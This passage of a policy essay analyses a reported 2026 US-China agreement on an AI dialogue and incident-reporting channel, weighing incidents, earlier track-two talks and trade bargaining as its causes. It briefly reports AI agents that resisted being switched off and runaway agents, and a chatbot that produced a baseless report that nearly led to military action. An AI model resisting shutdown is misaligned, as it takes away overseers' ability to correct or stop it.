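| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
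| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral channel | The same |

Most of the wording matches, so officials had probably settled the text together. The clearest disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement that Mint quotes, and kept its own term. The American term is misleading for readers of this subject because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so a Super Intelligence Dialogue could be entirely about chatbots and hacking.

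The two texts also don't specify which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) points out this gap in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Huxiu's author thinks the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. Beijing doesn't want Washington to set that threshold alone.

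### Did the November round take place?

A Chinese negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that China and the United States would move on to specifics in their November dialogue on AI. The account's commentary, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three subjects for the dialogue. The first is a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second is a set of rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't report them. The third is a broader discussion that gives other countries a voice.

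Bessent described a similar but gentler agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. He did not mention penalties for failing to report. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in its account of the speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that the two countries were still setting up the channel.

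Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese version, in which Xi called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but didn't mention weapons. VOA found no written statement that included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

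The 2026 understanding covers far more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented, and the only record of it so far is one official's television interview.

Trump's remarks showed a small change. He told reporters that he and Xi both thought safeguards, at least minimal ones, were positive. When asked what minimal safeguards would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

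UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said both governments had confirmed the working-level round for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 November, gave only the month. As of early December, neither government appears to have said whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

The silence may mean little, because China's commerce ministry took four days to confirm the September talks on AI, and a first technical meeting could easily end without a statement. Washington could also argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the exchange it had promised "by November". But when officials from the two countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) carried the Chinese ministry's account the next day.

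US-China relations worsened in the same fortnight. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 26 November, the day before the reported date of the AI round, the Chinese commerce ministry also condemned a US trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs (Huang and Xie, 2026, *商务部：坚决反对美对中国等经济体加征301关税*). If the round was delayed, the worsening relations would be one plausible reason.

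### Why did they agree in September?

Where extra effort would help most depends on what produced the agreement. If it was the summer's incidents, the best preparation is to have proposals ready for the next incident. If it was earlier talks, more such talks would be worth funding. If the agreement was only one more item on a summit list, outsiders may have had little to do with it.

The incidents best explain why the two governments chose a way to warn each other when AI goes wrong, rather than a harmless gesture such as a research exchange. On 21 September Bessent linked the proposed hotline to runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). There were signs of the same worry in China. Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, describes a September report connected to China's internet regulator that covers attacks on power and health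 systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. A new Chinese safety framework responds to recent cases, including agents that resisted being switched off.

The Huxiu article suggests a different incident. On 18 September CNN reported that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran that spring. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was baseless. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, which is very little time to turn a news report into a negotiating proposal, and neither government has connected the two. At most, the story probably made an existing idea look more urgent.

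The case for preparation starts in 2019, when the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial talks on AI and national security. In March 2024 a group of leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, such as systems that copy themselves without permission or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, and it is similarly hard to tell how much they mattered. Participants had access to officials, which they needed to influence policy, but nobody has published the kind of record that would prove they did.

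The agreement the two governments published doesn't look like the product of long preparation. It doesn't define an incident, and specialists who had spent years on the subject would have had a definition to offer. Finance and trade officials negotiated it, and the Chinese side said they were short of time. Still, earlier meetings may have made the idea familiar enough for busy officials to accept it quickly, a process Kingdon called softening up. The meetings could also matter more in the next stage, because groups like those that met have worked on the questions on the Chinese list for November.

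Summit bargaining explains the date and the venue. The AI item was part of an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a new trade council. The same two men led the talks on AI and trade. Beijing had a strong motive to maintain good relations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying China needs to stop a spiral of export controls. Military contacts also continued. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes two November meetings, one on avoiding clashes at sea and the other on crisis communication. An AI channel would fit a general effort to keep relations calm.

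Bargaining doesn't explain why the leaders picked AI, though. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade is much easier to advance than contentious subjects such as AI (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Officials who only wanted something to announce could have chosen an easier subject.

Some evidence that could separate the explanations may appear in the next few years.

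| Explanation | Would gain support from | Would lose support from |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Drafts showing that the idea of a channel first came up after July 2026 | A serious proposal from before July |
| Preparation | Negotiators' papers that use wording from unofficial meetings | Evidence that the negotiators had never seen that work |
| Bargaining | Proof that one side gave up something on trade to get the AI item | AI talks that carry on after trade talks collapse |

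The last test could come soon, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks incidents and trade bargaining are equally likely to be the main cause of the AI talks. She gives the talks a 60 percent chance of surviving a collapse of the truce if shared fear of incidents is behind them, and a 10 percent chance if they are a by-product of trade bargaining. If the truce collapses and the talks survive, her probability for the incidents explanation rises from 50 to 86 percent. If the talks stop, it falls only to 31 percent, because a bad enough quarrel might end even talks that both sides wanted.

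On present evidence, the summit probably gave Trump and Xi the occasion to discuss AI, and the two governments might otherwise have spent another year deciding who should talk to whom. The leaders would probably have said something vaguer if the recent incidents had not given them a specific subject. This is modestly encouraging for people who prepare proposals in advance, as long as the proposals are short enough for a treasury secretary to raise at a trade meeting.

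### How far is a warning line from a limit?

An incident channel doesn't limit AI development, so it wouldn't count as a success in any row of the base-rate table for AI limits. For the same reason, the September agreement shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a halt by much.

Even the channel needs much work. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says that anything involving the control of nuclear weapons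 should reach the two leaders quickly.

Some of this would also help a halt agreement. A government that required companies to report when an agent escaped would know more about its own industry, and two governments with a shared definition of loss of control could discuss a limit in the same terms. But they would still have to choose a maximum size for training runs, count the chips, admit inspectors and decide how to respond to violations. No published agenda includes any of these steps. The US trade representative said chip export controls weren't up for discussion either, according to Huxiu.

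Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes closer to shared standards. In the Caixin piece, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries then discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write such duties into its own laws, which would avoid the problem of foreign inspectors. The duties would not limit how powerful a model a developer could build.

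American officials have also tried to stop the talks from leading to anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He has reason to say this to a domestic audience whatever the negotiators are doing, but it means that one of the two parties has explicitly rejected the channel as a first step toward a halt.

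### The most they can manage, or a first step?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He argues that neither country has much reason to hold back in the race, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He does think talks can help both governments understand the risks.

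Chan says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable about approving discussions with China. This supports McGuire's pessimism about limits, because the same confidence is a reason not to accept a halt, which would stop the United States from using its lead. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Others think small steps could lead to further cooperation. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction. These views are compatible with McGuire's, because he describes the relationship as it is now and they describe what might change it. The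 views would conflict if the two countries had a working channel for two years and still refused any commitment that required them to give something up.

Supporters of the channel often compare it with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The partial test ban followed within two months, but that is weak evidence that the hotline led to it, because the test ban talks were already five years old and the Cuban missile crisis helps explain both agreements. A closer precedent is the accord of September 1971, in which the two governments promised to warn each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. They signed their first limits on missiles eight months later, but the accident accord had itself come out of the talks on those limits, which began in 1969. In both cases the warning arrangement accompanied a larger negotiation that was already under way, whereas Washington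 and Beijing have no such negotiation on AI.

A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information, but nobody can test that until an incident occurs that one government would rather not discuss.
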